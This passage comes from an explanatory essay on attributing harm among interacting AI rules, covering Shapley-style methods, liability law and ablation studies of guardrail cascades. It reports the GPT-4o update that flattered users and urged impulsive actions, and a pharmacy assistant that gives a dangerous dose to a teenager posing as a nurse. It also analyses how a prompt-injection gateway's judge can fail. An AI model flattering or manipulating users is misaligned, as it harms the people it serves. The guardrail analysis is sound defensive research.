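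This is weak evidence that the smaller set is better, because Wilkins and Ma chose the deletions and measured the improvement on the same 112 cases. They planned to repeat the test with 30 per cent of the cases held out, but had not yet done so. The improvement was also narrow. Correct diagnoses of primary brain tumours rose from 3 to 10 out of 16, which equals the entire net gain, while correct diagnoses of bacterial meningitis fell from 14 to 12. In a simple count of correct answers, missing bacterial meningitis, which can kill within days if untreated, matters no more than missing a tension headache, although the method does allow users to give some cases more weight.

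### Splitting the harm among sets of rules

A quantity named after the economist John Harsanyi makes the idea of an interaction exact. The Harsanyi dividend of a set of rules is the harm that occurs with the whole set in force, minus the dividends of all the smaller sets within it. *shapiq* (2024), which presents software for calculating interactions, gives an equivalent formula:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

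The sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. For the pharmacy, the dividends are:

- {D}, {C} and {P}: 0 each, because no rule does harm alone.
- {D, C}: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.
- {D, P}: also 1, by the same calculation.
- {C, P}: 0, because without D there is no exact dose to release.
- {D, C, P}: 1 − 1 − 1 − 0 = −1, the harm with all three rules minus the dividends of the pairs.

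The −1 corrects the same double counting as in the derivation of the Shapley values. It does not mean that the third rule made the teenager safer. The dividends of a set and all its subsets always add up to v for that set, and no other measure has this property.

Whether a rule is harmless alone depends on the baseline. If, without D, the assistant would still give the dangerous dose half the time, then C and P each have a dividend of 0.5. The dividends of {D, C} and {D, P} fall to 0.5 each, and those of {C, P} and the full set are each −0.5. An auditor would now call both release rules harmful on their own, although neither has changed.

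### One number for each pair

Ten rules have 1,023 dividends, so an auditor may prefer to report one number for each pair. The starting point is a calculation that Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call a discrete derivative. For rules i and j, with the set T of other rules in force, it is

Δ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

This is the change in i's marginal contribution when j is added. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every T, with weights |T|! × (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!. With three rules, only one rule besides i and j can be on or off, and each case has a weight of 1/2.

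| Pair | Third rule off | Third rule on | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and C | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 | +1/2 |
| D and P | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 | +1/2 |
| C and P | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | −1/2 |

Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, trace the index to a 1993 proposal by Murofushi and Soneda for pairs, which Grabisch extended to larger groups in 1997. A positive index suggests that the rules combine like "and", with each making the other more harmful, while a negative one suggests that they combine like "or". The index of −1/2 for C and P suggests that removing only one of them may achieve little.

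These readings reverse for guardrails, which reduce harm. Suppose harm is certain without a filter and either of two filters would stop it. Then v is 1 with neither filter and 0 with one or both, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1, even though the filters are substitutes.

Rules can interact even when their index is 0. In the case of Paul's car, any two of Able, Baker and Charlie could push it over the edge, but nobody could have moved it alone. The interaction between Able and Baker is +1 if Charlie does not push and −1 if he does, which averages to an index of 0. The same is true of every pair. The dividends, which are +1 for each pair and −2 for all three people, still show the interactions.

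The interaction indices are not shares of the harm either, because the Shapley values of the single rules already sum to the whole harm. Adding the interactions changes that total unless they cancel out. Tsai and colleagues explain that the Shapley value's four conditions do not determine a unique index when extended to interactions. The Shapley-Taylor index reports sets only up to a chosen size, such as pairs, and assigns the effects of larger sets to the sets of that size. Their own index, Faith-Shap, finds the numbers for single rules and pairs that best approximate v. These methods give different results for the pharmacy.

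| Measure | D | C | P | D with C | D with P | C with P | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | – | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | – | 1 |

Faith-Shap gives D the same individual figure as C and P, and D's greater importance appears only in the figures for pairs. The first three columns alone could easily mislead a reader. When there are few rules, it is better for an auditor to publish the dividends, which involve no averaging.

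### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

The best-known modern candidate for a harmful interaction is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company often tests minor training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it before launch.

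During training, the model learns to give answers that score well on several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably increased the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

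Suppose the primary signal takes 5 points off a flattering answer, and each of three such changes adds 2 points to it. With one or two of the changes, flattery still loses points overall, but with all three it gains 1 point and the model learns to flatter. If the auditor measures harm by whether the model flatters, the whole harm is the dividend of the three changes together, but if the auditor measures points, the effects add up and there is no interaction. An auditor who claims that changes interacted should therefore specify what they measured.

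OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

The evidence that the changes were sound alone is also incomplete. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The individual changes could have looked beneficial because nobody had measured sycophancy. If the ratings signal alone would have made the model sycophantic, it was a defective rule that passed an inadequate test. To find out, OpenAI would have to train models with different subsets of the changes and measure sycophancy in each, but its account includes no such comparison.

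The company could stop the harm without knowing which changes had caused it. On the Sunday night after launch, it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous model. Restoring it removed all the changes at once, so the company could not learn from this which ones mattered.

### Changes that overlap in time

Several changes can cause trouble in the same month without interacting. In August and early September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), one bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler fault sometimes discarded the most likely next word. Each bug could do harm by itself. Their mixed symptoms made them hard to diagnose, but that does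 not show that they made one another worse.

Two of the bugs interacted with other changes. The routing bug at first affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised this share, which peaked at 16 per cent two days later. If the traffic change would have been harmless without the bug, the dividend of the pair was 16 − 0.8 = 15.2 percentage points at the peak.

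In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem, and it happened to hide the deeper compiler fault. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it would have been safe without the hidden fault. An auditor who examined only the August change might blame the engineers who made it and overlook the older fault.

The company's next major investigation of this sort concerned Claude Code, its coding agent. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed users' complaints to three changes:

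- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. The setting worked as intended, but the company later decided that it was the wrong trade-off.
- On 26 March, it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning from idle sessions once. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its answers short. The company concluded that this instruction hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

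Only the last of these is a claim about interaction, and the published evidence for it is limited. Engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop. This is a version of the but-for test, so the result combines a line's own effect with its interactions with the other lines. Separating the two would require testing the instruction without the other prompt changes.

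Outside investigators can document a decline without being able to separate its causes. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching code first to editing it first. But outsiders could not switch Anthropic's changes on and off to test them.

It can also be premature to conclude that a combination of causes is to blame. In autumn 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no single large cause and believed the problems came from "a combination of shifts in behavior over time" and several smaller faults. To narrow the search, the team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a system on or off.

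The investigation missed at least one defect. In January 2026 Fitch, an outside developer, traced it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security measure that ran when Codex started, which gave the tools Codex launched different environment settings from those in the user's session. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. This defect cannot explain all the complaints, which began around the launch of a new model on 15 September, before the first affected version shipped on 1 October. But a team that stops looking once it has blamed a combination may leave an ordinary bug in place.

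### When to report an interaction

If someone has to pay for a loss, the auditor may have to divide the harm among the rules, even if no rule would have caused it alone. For repair or prevention, it is better to report the responsible rules as a set when each rule meets its specification, the rules do little harm alone, and the set's dividend is large. The pharmacy's report could then state that D causes the harm with either C or P, and that the release rules can substitute for each other. An engineer would find the same repairs from this report as from the minimal preventing sets. Questions about blame would go to whoever approved the combination, since separate reviews of the rules might have found nothing wrong.

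Interactions are harder to measure than the effects of single rules. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 conversations with each on/off combination of two rules and finds harm rates of around 5 per cent. The margin of error for one rate is about 1.4 percentage points at the 95 per cent level. Calculating the interaction combines all four rates, which doubles the margin to about 2.7 points. The auditor could not distinguish an interaction of 2 points from chance, and halving the margin would take four times as many conversations.

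An audit based on dividends, like any audit that uses only v, would not show the order in which the rules acted. Nor would it show how often other users meet the conditions of D and a release rule.

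## Dividing liability in law, and the incentives each division creates

When several parties are liable for one loss, a court has to decide how much the victim can claim from each of them and how they should share the cost afterwards. Suppose three companies supplied rules D, C and P, and the overdose caused a loss of $60,000. Ferey and Dehez distinguish three arrangements:

- Joint liability: each company owes the family the full $60,000, and a company that pays has no claim against the others.
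- Several liability: each company owes the family only its own share.
- Joint and several liability: each company owes the family the full $60,000, but a company that pays can recover the others' shares from them. Lawyers call this recovery contribution.

If the suppliers share the loss by its Shapley values, D's supplier owes $40,000 and the other two owe $10,000 each. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect everything from C's supplier, which can then claim $40,000 from D's supplier and $10,000 from P's. If D's supplier is bankrupt, the other suppliers bear its $40,000, whereas under several liability the family would lose that money. Joint and several liability also lets the family collect before anyone has worked out the shares, so the suppliers argue over percentages among themselves.

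### Causation first, then responsibility

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, recommends dividing liability in two steps. The court first divides the loss into the parts that different groups of people caused. For each part, it then assigns everyone in the group a percentage that reflects their degree of responsibility, including how badly they behaved.

Ferey and Dehez find the same logic in an English case, Webb v Barclays Bank (2001). Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, stumbled on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for £165,953 and sought contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal attributed £53,945 of the loss to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. It held the bank solely responsible for the fall. It held the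 trust 75 per cent responsible for the amputation and the bank 25 per cent, because the bank's negligence had brought Mrs Webb to the doctors.

- The bank's share: £53,945 + £28,002 = £81,947
- The trust's share: £84,006

If a court had applied 25 and 75 per cent to the whole loss in one step, the bank would have paid £41,488, less than the cost of the fall, and the trust would have paid £124,465, more than the cost of the amputation. The *Restatement* objects to one-step calculations because they can make people pay for harm those people did not cause.

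Ferey and Dehez show that the two-step method gives a weighted Shapley value. The ordinary Shapley value splits each simple harm equally among the parties needed to cause it, while the weighted version splits it in proportion to weights that here represent responsibility. With equal weights, the bank and the trust would each have paid £56,004 for the amputation.

For three parties who act in sequence, let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the damage added at each stage, and let the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to 1. The parties then pay:

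- First party: d₁ + [w₁ / (w₁ + w₂)] × d₂ + w₁ × d₃
- Second party: [w₂ / (w₁ + w₂)] × d₂ + w₂ × d₃
- Third party: w₃ × d₃

The *Restatement* gives an example that fits this formula. Ann parks dangerously, and Ben carelessly crashes into her car. While Ben stands in the road inspecting the damage, Carl carelessly drives into him. Suppose the damage to Ben's car is $6,000, the damages for his injuries are $90,000, and the weights are 20 per cent for Ann, 30 per cent for Ben and 50 per cent for Carl. Ann's parking did no damage by itself, so d₁ is 0.

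| | Ben's car | Ben's injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $2,400 | $18,000 | $20,400 |
| Ben | $3,600 | $27,000 | $30,600 |
| Carl | $0 | $45,000 | $45,000 |

Ben is also the victim, so his $30,600 comes off his compensation.

The two methods match slightly less closely than this example suggests, because the *Restatement* allows a jury to choose new percentages for each part of the loss, whereas a weighted Shapley value uses one set of weights throughout. Suppose the jury kept Ann and Ben's shares of the car damage but held Ann 30 per cent responsible for the injuries and Ben 20 per cent. The totals would still equal a weighted Shapley value, but its weights would be about 29, 21 and 50 per cent, which the jury did not choose for any part of the loss.

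The first step also requires evidence about what would have happened if each party had behaved properly. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, consider two firms that are each allowed to emit 10 units of pollution. One emits 15 and the other 25. The loss in dollars is the square of total emissions, so it is $1,600. If the smaller polluter had kept to its limit, the loss would have been $1,225, so its negligence added $375. A court without evidence for that comparison might instead ask what would have happened if the firm had emitted nothing, which raises the figure to $975. If nobody can measure the loss without the firm's emissions either, the firm might be liable for the full $1,600.

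Once the victim has proved that a defendant's negligence caused some of the damage, the defendant must produce the evidence for dividing the damage. A software supplier therefore has a financial reason to keep a safe version of its rule that investigators can run for comparison.

### Contributing without being necessary

The two steps are harder to apply to overdetermined harms. If a court uses the but-for test in the first step, it will find that neither C nor P caused the harm, and it will never apply the second step to their suppliers.

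Ferey and Dehez argue that a party can contribute to a harm without being necessary for it, because its act may be decisive when only some of the others act, as with each push in the case of Paul's car. They also discuss an example from the legal scholar Michael Green, in which 100 units of asbestos exposure are enough to cause lung cancer and 21 companies each expose the victim to 5 units. Any 20 of the companies would have caused the disease without the other one, so the but-for test clears all 21, while the Shapley value charges each 1/21 of the loss.

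Other lawyers also count causes that were not necessary for the harm, but for different reasons. Jane Stapleton, whose work Ferey and Dehez cite, would count any factor that contributed positively to the mechanism behind the harm. If the pharmacy's check reads C first and stops, P contributes nothing to the mechanism, so P's supplier would owe nothing. A Shapley calculation based only on the harm function would still charge the supplier $10,000. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules, presume equal shares when no activity caused the whole damage or any identifiable part of it. On a natural reading, each of the three suppliers would owe $20,000.

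Ferey and Dehez's standard of fairness can require a division that they doubt is fair, and in some cases no division can meet it. Their article on harms that arise in sequence calls a division "unobjectionable" if every group pays at least what it would have caused alone and no more than the additional damage it caused. Weighted Shapley values always meet this standard when harms build up in sequence. In the pharmacy, neither C nor P added any damage once the other rules were in force, so the only unobjectionable division charges D's supplier the full $60,000. The salmon pond has the same structure, and Ferey and Dehez say that charging the large polluter for everything could hardly be considered fair. They acknowledge that no division meets the standard for the two fires, because each person would have to pay at least the whole loss and at most nothing.

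Weights can also backfire when rules are substitutes. Suppose a court considers C's supplier three times as much at fault as each of the others, and so gives C a weight of 3 and D and P weights of 1 each. Under the weighted Shapley value, D's supplier then owes $33,000, C's $9,000 and P's $18,000. Tripling C's weight cuts its supplier's bill by $1,000 and almost doubles P's supplier's bill, because a rule with a larger weight tends to come later in the order, and C completes the harm only if it comes before P.

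A court could avoid this result by multiplying each ordinary Shapley share by the supplier's degree of fault and rescaling. D's supplier would owe $30,000, C's $22,500 and P's $7,500.

### Whether it pays to be careful

Dividing a past loss also affects future behaviour, because people who expect to pay for carelessness have a reason to take care. Economists generally thought the but-for test gave people enough reason. In 1980 Steven Shavell proved that if everyone else is careful, each person does best by being careful too. Universal care is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

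Lando and Schweizer show that it can also be an equilibrium for everyone to be careless. In their example, two firms can each spend 49 to avoid polluting a river. If one firm pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth 1, so preventing all the pollution costs 98, which is less than the 100 lost if both firms pollute.

If both firms pollute, each is the but-for cause of only 30 deaths, because the other alone would have killed 70. Neither firm will spend 49 to avoid paying 30, so both keep polluting. Together they pay for only 60 of the 100 deaths they cause.

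Lando and Schweizer prove that this cannot happen if the careless parties together always pay for the whole loss and a careful party pays nothing. If the two firms must cover all 100 fish, at least one of them owes 50 or more and would save money by spending 49 on prevention. The other firm then faces a bill of 70 alone, so it also spends the 49. This holds however a court splits the 100. The NESS test gives good incentives because it lets the victim recover the whole loss. So does the Shapley value, which charges each firm the average of 70 and 30, or 50.

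The same reasoning applies to the pharmacy's suppliers. Suppose the overdose is certain to happen unless someone acts. Tightening release rules C and P would cost $20,000 each, and withdrawing D would cost $50,000 because real clinicians would lose exact doses. The cheapest way to prevent the overdose is to tighten both C and P for $40,000, so a court should find their suppliers careless but not the supplier of D.

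Under the but-for test, neither careless supplier owes anything as long as the other does nothing. If the two split the loss by the Shapley value, each owes $30,000 and would do better to spend $20,000 on tightening its rule. But if an auditor divides the loss among all three suppliers, they owe $40,000, $10,000 and $10,000. Each then owes less than its own repair would cost, so none of them repairs its rule. To encourage care, the court therefore has to leave out the parties who were careful, as well as make the shares add up to the whole loss.

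These results assume that the parties act simultaneously. Lando and Schweizer do not analyse cases where one party sees what another has done before choosing, though they suggest that it may then be enough to hold the first party liable. People often add software rules one at a time, and whoever writes a later rule can usually read the earlier ones. Lando and Schweizer also note that the careless equilibrium may disappear if accidents are rare and independent, because two careless acts would seldom cause harm at the same time. They do not consider whether broader liability might discourage useful activities.

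When harms arise in sequence, shares that add up to the loss may not give the best incentives. Ferey and Dehez note that minimizing the total cost to society can require the first wrongdoer to pay for the whole loss and the second to pay for all the additional damage. In Mrs Webb's case, the bank would have paid £165,953 and the trust £112,008. Each would have paid for all the harm that its own care could have prevented, but together they would have paid £277,961 for a loss of £165,953. Ferey and Dehez suggest choosing the division that gives the best incentives from those they consider unobjectionable.

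Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test, partly because it can account for mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse forgets to give it. The patient survives but gets worse for lack of treatment. If a death costs 10 and the setback costs 1, the doctor's Shapley value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and the nurse's is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−9) = −4. Since the total loss is 1, Lando and Schweizer would charge it all to the doctor. Under the NESS test, the nurse would be liable for all of it, even though the nurse's oversight saved the patient's life. Auditors could face the same choice when a faulty filter happens to block a dangerous reply.

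### When better behaviour brings more blame

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers software agents that work together towards a shared reward. The blame to be divided is the gap between the reward they earned and the highest they could have earned. The value of a set of agents is how much its members could have increased the reward while the others behaved as they did.

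Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that an agent should not receive more blame for changing its behaviour in a way that improves the result. They prove that no method can guarantee this and also meet the conditions of efficiency, symmetry and the null player, all of which the Shapley value satisfies. Their proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2:

- If both choose 0, the reward is 0.
- If one chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2, the reward is 2.
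- Every other combination gives a reward of 0.9.

Suppose both agents choose 0. They miss a reward of 2, which either could have secured by switching to 2, so each gets a blame of 1. Now suppose agent 1 switches to 1 while agent 2 stays at 0. The reward rises to 0.9, so the shortfall drops to 1.1. But agent 2 can no longer do anything to improve the result, so agent 1 gets all the blame, and its blame rises from 1 to 1.1.

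This is compatible with Lando and Schweizer's result. They compare carelessness with full due care, which reduces a party's liability to zero. If agent 1 had switched to 2 instead of 1, there would have been no shortfall and no blame. The Shapley value can therefore reward a complete repair while penalizing a partial one. This matters for software because engineers often improve a rule in small steps.

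Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where one agent steered through a grid of hazards and a second could override its moves at a small penalty. The second agent performed best when it had an accurate model of the first, but under the Shapley and Banzhaf values it received the least blame when its model was inaccurate. A company that sells monitoring software could similarly owe less if it misjudged the agent its product monitors.

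The Banzhaf value can also assign more blame than there is to share, as it does in the pharmacy example. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that this also happened in a test with four agents, where at least two had to change their behaviour to improve the result.

They propose an alternative called average participation. For each possible set of agents, it splits the improvement they could have made equally among the members who matter, then averages over all the sets. The method never assigns more blame than the total shortfall, and it increases an agent's blame for an improvement only if the change affects which agents matter. In the pharmacy, it gives D 1/3 and each release rule 4/21. These shares cover only 5/7 of the loss, which would leave the family about $17,000 short, so the method is better suited to scoring agents than to compensating victims.

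### Splitting, copying and merging rules

A supplier's share also depends on how engineers have divided up the system. As in the earlier example, splitting D into two instructions that the harm needs jointly raises D's total share from 2/3 to 5/6, although the assistant behaves as before. The harm can now be written as one that needs C and both halves of D, plus one that needs P and both halves of D, minus one that needs all four rules. Each term is divided equally among the rules it needs, so each half of D gets 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/4 = 5/12, and C and P each get 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

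Now suppose D stays whole, but someone adds a third release rule, R, whose condition the teenager also met. D completes the harm in every order except the quarter in which it comes first, so its share is 3/4. C, P and R divide the remaining quarter equally, for 1/12 each.

| System | D (total) | C | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | – |
| D split in two | $50,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | – |
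| Third release rule added | $45,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

These changes create perverse incentives. If one company owns both C and P, adding the equally careless rule R cuts its bill from $20,000 to $15,000. If another company adds R, the bill for C halves even though C hasn't changed, and D's supplier pays $5,000 more for a decision it had no part in. A supplier that wrote D as two instructions could save $10,000 by combining them.

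Mergers have a similar effect. If 20 of the 21 asbestos companies merged, the new company would have supplied 100 units, which is enough to cause the disease. The last company's share would fall from 1/21 to zero, even though the victim's exposure to its asbestos had not changed.

Adjusting the weights solves only part of the problem. Giving each half of D half the usual weight restores D's total share to 2/3. But if P's supplier replaces P with two copies, giving each copy half weight raises D's bill to $52,000, even more than the $45,000 D would pay with equal weights.

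Dividing liability by company instead of by rule removes the reward for copying. If one company owns all the release rules, it and D's supplier pay $30,000 each, however many release rules there are. The result still depends on who owns what, as it did in the asbestos merger. Suppliers would do well to write the list of components and the method of division into their contracts before any accident, when none of them knows which choice would save it money.

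### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) repeals the EU's 1985 product liability directive. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so an assistant already in service by then is not covered. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

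Software counts as a product under the directive, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) highlights a recital under which developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it, which could help when two filters are dangerous only in combination. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", as seems true of many guardrails, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose.

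A component can be intangible, so a filter supplied by another company could count as one. The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a defective component if it integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective, unless it proves that the defect came from the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. If C and P both worked as ordered and the danger came from using them together, their suppliers could rely on this defence, leaving the company that combined them to pay.

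Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from software updates under their control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. A company remains just as liable even if someone outside the case also contributed to the damage, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. The teenager's false claim to be a nurse could therefore affect the family's compensation.

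A company that pays can seek recourse from the others under national law. The directive provides no formula for the shares, so it leaves open which of the methods above to use. It allows a manufacturer to waive its right of recourse by contract against the supplier of a software component, if the supplier was a small company when it put the software on the market. A small filter supplier with such a waiver would owe the manufacturer nothing, whatever its Shapley share.

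The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier:

- If the victim presents a plausible claim, the court can require the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes the causal link.
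- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely.

Companies can rebut all these presumptions, but the directive does not define a causal link, so it does not settle what happens when a harm is overdetermined. In the earlier example, a bug stopped C from checking licence numbers. An overdose is typical of such a defect, so a court would presume that C caused it. C's supplier could reply that P would have released the dose anyway. That reply might succeed in a court that insists on the but-for test, but it should fail in one that accepts the NESS test.

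### Liability shares in an audit

An audit prepared for a dispute over contribution would report how much each supplier owes and the list of components, standard of care and method of division used to calculate it. It would not show the pharmacy which repair is cheapest, and it would leave out near misses. If the teenager had read the dangerous dose but never acted on it, there would be no loss to divide, but the same three rules would still be in place for the next user.

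## Measuring what each layer of a guardrail contributes

The eight values in the pharmacy's table came from a set of equations. For a real system, an auditor has to measure them with ablations, which are experiments that disable part of the system and record how the results change. An ablation applies the but-for test to a whole set of test cases. Its results are harder to interpret when the parts interact, as the layers of a guardrail often do.

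Many guardrails are cascades, in which filters that need little compute handle the easy inputs and a judge that needs more is used only for the borderline ones. Suppose the pharmacy puts a cascade in front of its assistant. A list of patterns blocks plainly dangerous messages. A small classifier scores the rest, letting through those with low scores and blocking those with high ones. A larger model judges the messages in between, and the system blocks anything still unresolved.

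To find out what the larger model contributes, an engineer might switch it off and count how many more dangerous messages get through. But the borderline messages would still arrive, and the engineer would have to decide what happens to them. The system could:

- let them through;
- leave them unresolved, so that the default blocks them; or
- follow the fallback that the developers wrote for times when the judge is unavailable.

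These are three baselines for the same component. If the messages go through by default, almost any judge will look useful, even one that answers at random, because it will block some attacks. If the default is to block them all, the judge can't be credited with stopping any attack, because it can only release messages.

### Four operations on one judge

In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) measured how much this choice matters in BARBICAN, their research group's gateway that screens AI agents' tool calls for malicious instructions. Its early layers look for known attack patterns and compare each text with typical attacks. A small neural classifier judges the borderline cases, and the gateway blocks whatever remains unresolved.

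They ran 25,000 prompts through it, half of them attacks and half harmless. The gateway blocked 80.67 per cent of the attacks and 4.16 per cent of the harmless prompts. Only 7,453 prompts reached the judge, and the gateway released just 12 of these. The study compares four operations, all of which researchers report as ablation:

- Deletion switches the judge off.
- Constant substitution leaves the judge in place but overwrites all its answers with one fixed verdict, either "malicious" or "benign".
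- Repair corrects a fault in the judge and changes nothing else.
- Transplant puts a different classifier in the judge's position.

| Operation on the judge | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Deletion, letting its inputs through | 674 |
| Deletion, leaving its inputs unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion, using the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Constant substitution, always "malicious" | 12 |
| Constant substitution, always "benign" | 140 |
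| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

A conventional ablation would report the largest figure, but that figure combines the effect of removing the judge with the effect of losing the default block, the rule that blocks unresolved cases. With the judge off and its inputs let through, the share of attacks blocked fell from 80.67 to 75.29 per cent. The default block no longer applied to the borderline inputs. A later check blocked 6,767 of them again, and the gateway released the other 686. It had released 12 of those before, so 674 outcomes changed. Most of these changes therefore came from losing the default block.

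Leaving the inputs unresolved changed only 135 decisions, because the default still blocked most of them. The gateway's own fallback treats a missing judge like a "malicious" verdict, so it blocked all of these inputs. That changed the decisions on only the 12 prompts that the working judge had released. All 12 were attacks, so when "off" means using this fallback, the gateway worked slightly better without its judge.

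Constant substitution avoids the problem because the judge's inputs still take their normal route through the system. One constant changed 12 decisions and the other changed 140. These 152 inputs, all attacks, are the only ones whose outcome the judge's verdicts could affect.

### The most a judge can contribute

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş derive a bound on what any judge in such a position can change:

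1. A "malicious" verdict always leads to a block.
2. A "benign" verdict leads to a release only if a separate release rule accepts the input. Otherwise the default blocks it.
3. Let A be the set of borderline inputs that the release rule would accept. The system blocks every other borderline input whatever the judge answers. Two judges can therefore produce different outcomes only on A, and replacing one with the other can't change more decisions than A has members.
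4. A judge that always answers "malicious" blocks all of A. Another judge can improve on it only by releasing harmless inputs, so the most it can gain is the number of harmless inputs in A.
5. A judge that always answers "benign" releases all of A. Another judge can improve on it only by blocking attacks, so the most it can gain is the number of attacks in A.

A judge can therefore beat the better of the two constants by at most the smaller of these two numbers. In BARBICAN, A held 152 attacks and no harmless inputs, so even a perfect judge could not have beaten a constant "malicious" verdict. The inputs that reached the judge from the early layers were 96.82 per cent attacks. Only 237 were harmless prompts, and the release rule accepted none of them.

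The bound depends on three assumptions. The release rule must use only the judge's verdict, not other outputs such as its confidence. The judge must not affect inputs that never reach it. And the decision on one input must not change how the system treats later ones, as it would if the system kept a list of suspicious users. BARBICAN has a rule that can break the third assumption, but it never fired in the main run and changed at most one decision in the other tests of the judge.

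Repair and transplant gave the results that the bound predicts. A faulty setting had been garbling the judge's input. A standard measure of its accuracy, the probability that it scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, was 0.392, worse than guessing. Correcting the setting raised this to 0.855, but the gateway then blocked slightly fewer attacks, 80.34 per cent instead of 80.67. The repaired judge answered "benign" about twice as often. Because nearly all its inputs were attacks, 93.3 per cent of those answers were wrong, and the gateway released 53 attacks instead of 12.

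For the transplant, the researchers used Prompt Guard 2, an attack classifier from Meta that scored 0.916 on the same borderline inputs. It correctly recognized 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway still blocked all of them. When they put the same classifier in an earlier layer, where its scores helped decide which prompts reached the judge, it changed 1,015 decisions. The gateway then blocked more attacks and fewer harmless prompts.

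An engineer who saw only the deletion result might have spent months improving the judge, when loosening the release rule or improving an earlier layer would have helped more.

### Where a judge does matter

To see whether other cascades behave like this, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated one using public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 sorted the prompts, and Llama Guard 3, another of Meta's safety classifiers, classified the borderline cases. The 3,541 inputs that reached Llama Guard 3 were split almost evenly between attacks and harmless prompts. Set A contained 2,009 of them, 1,231 harmless and 778 attacks.

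A judge could have made at most 778 more correct decisions than the better constant. Llama Guard 3 made 519 more, two thirds of the maximum. Deletion changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on what happened to the judge's inputs, so neither result was far from the size of A. When the thresholds were then changed so that at least 97 per cent of the judge's inputs were attacks, no judge could have gained more than 80 decisions out of 3,000.

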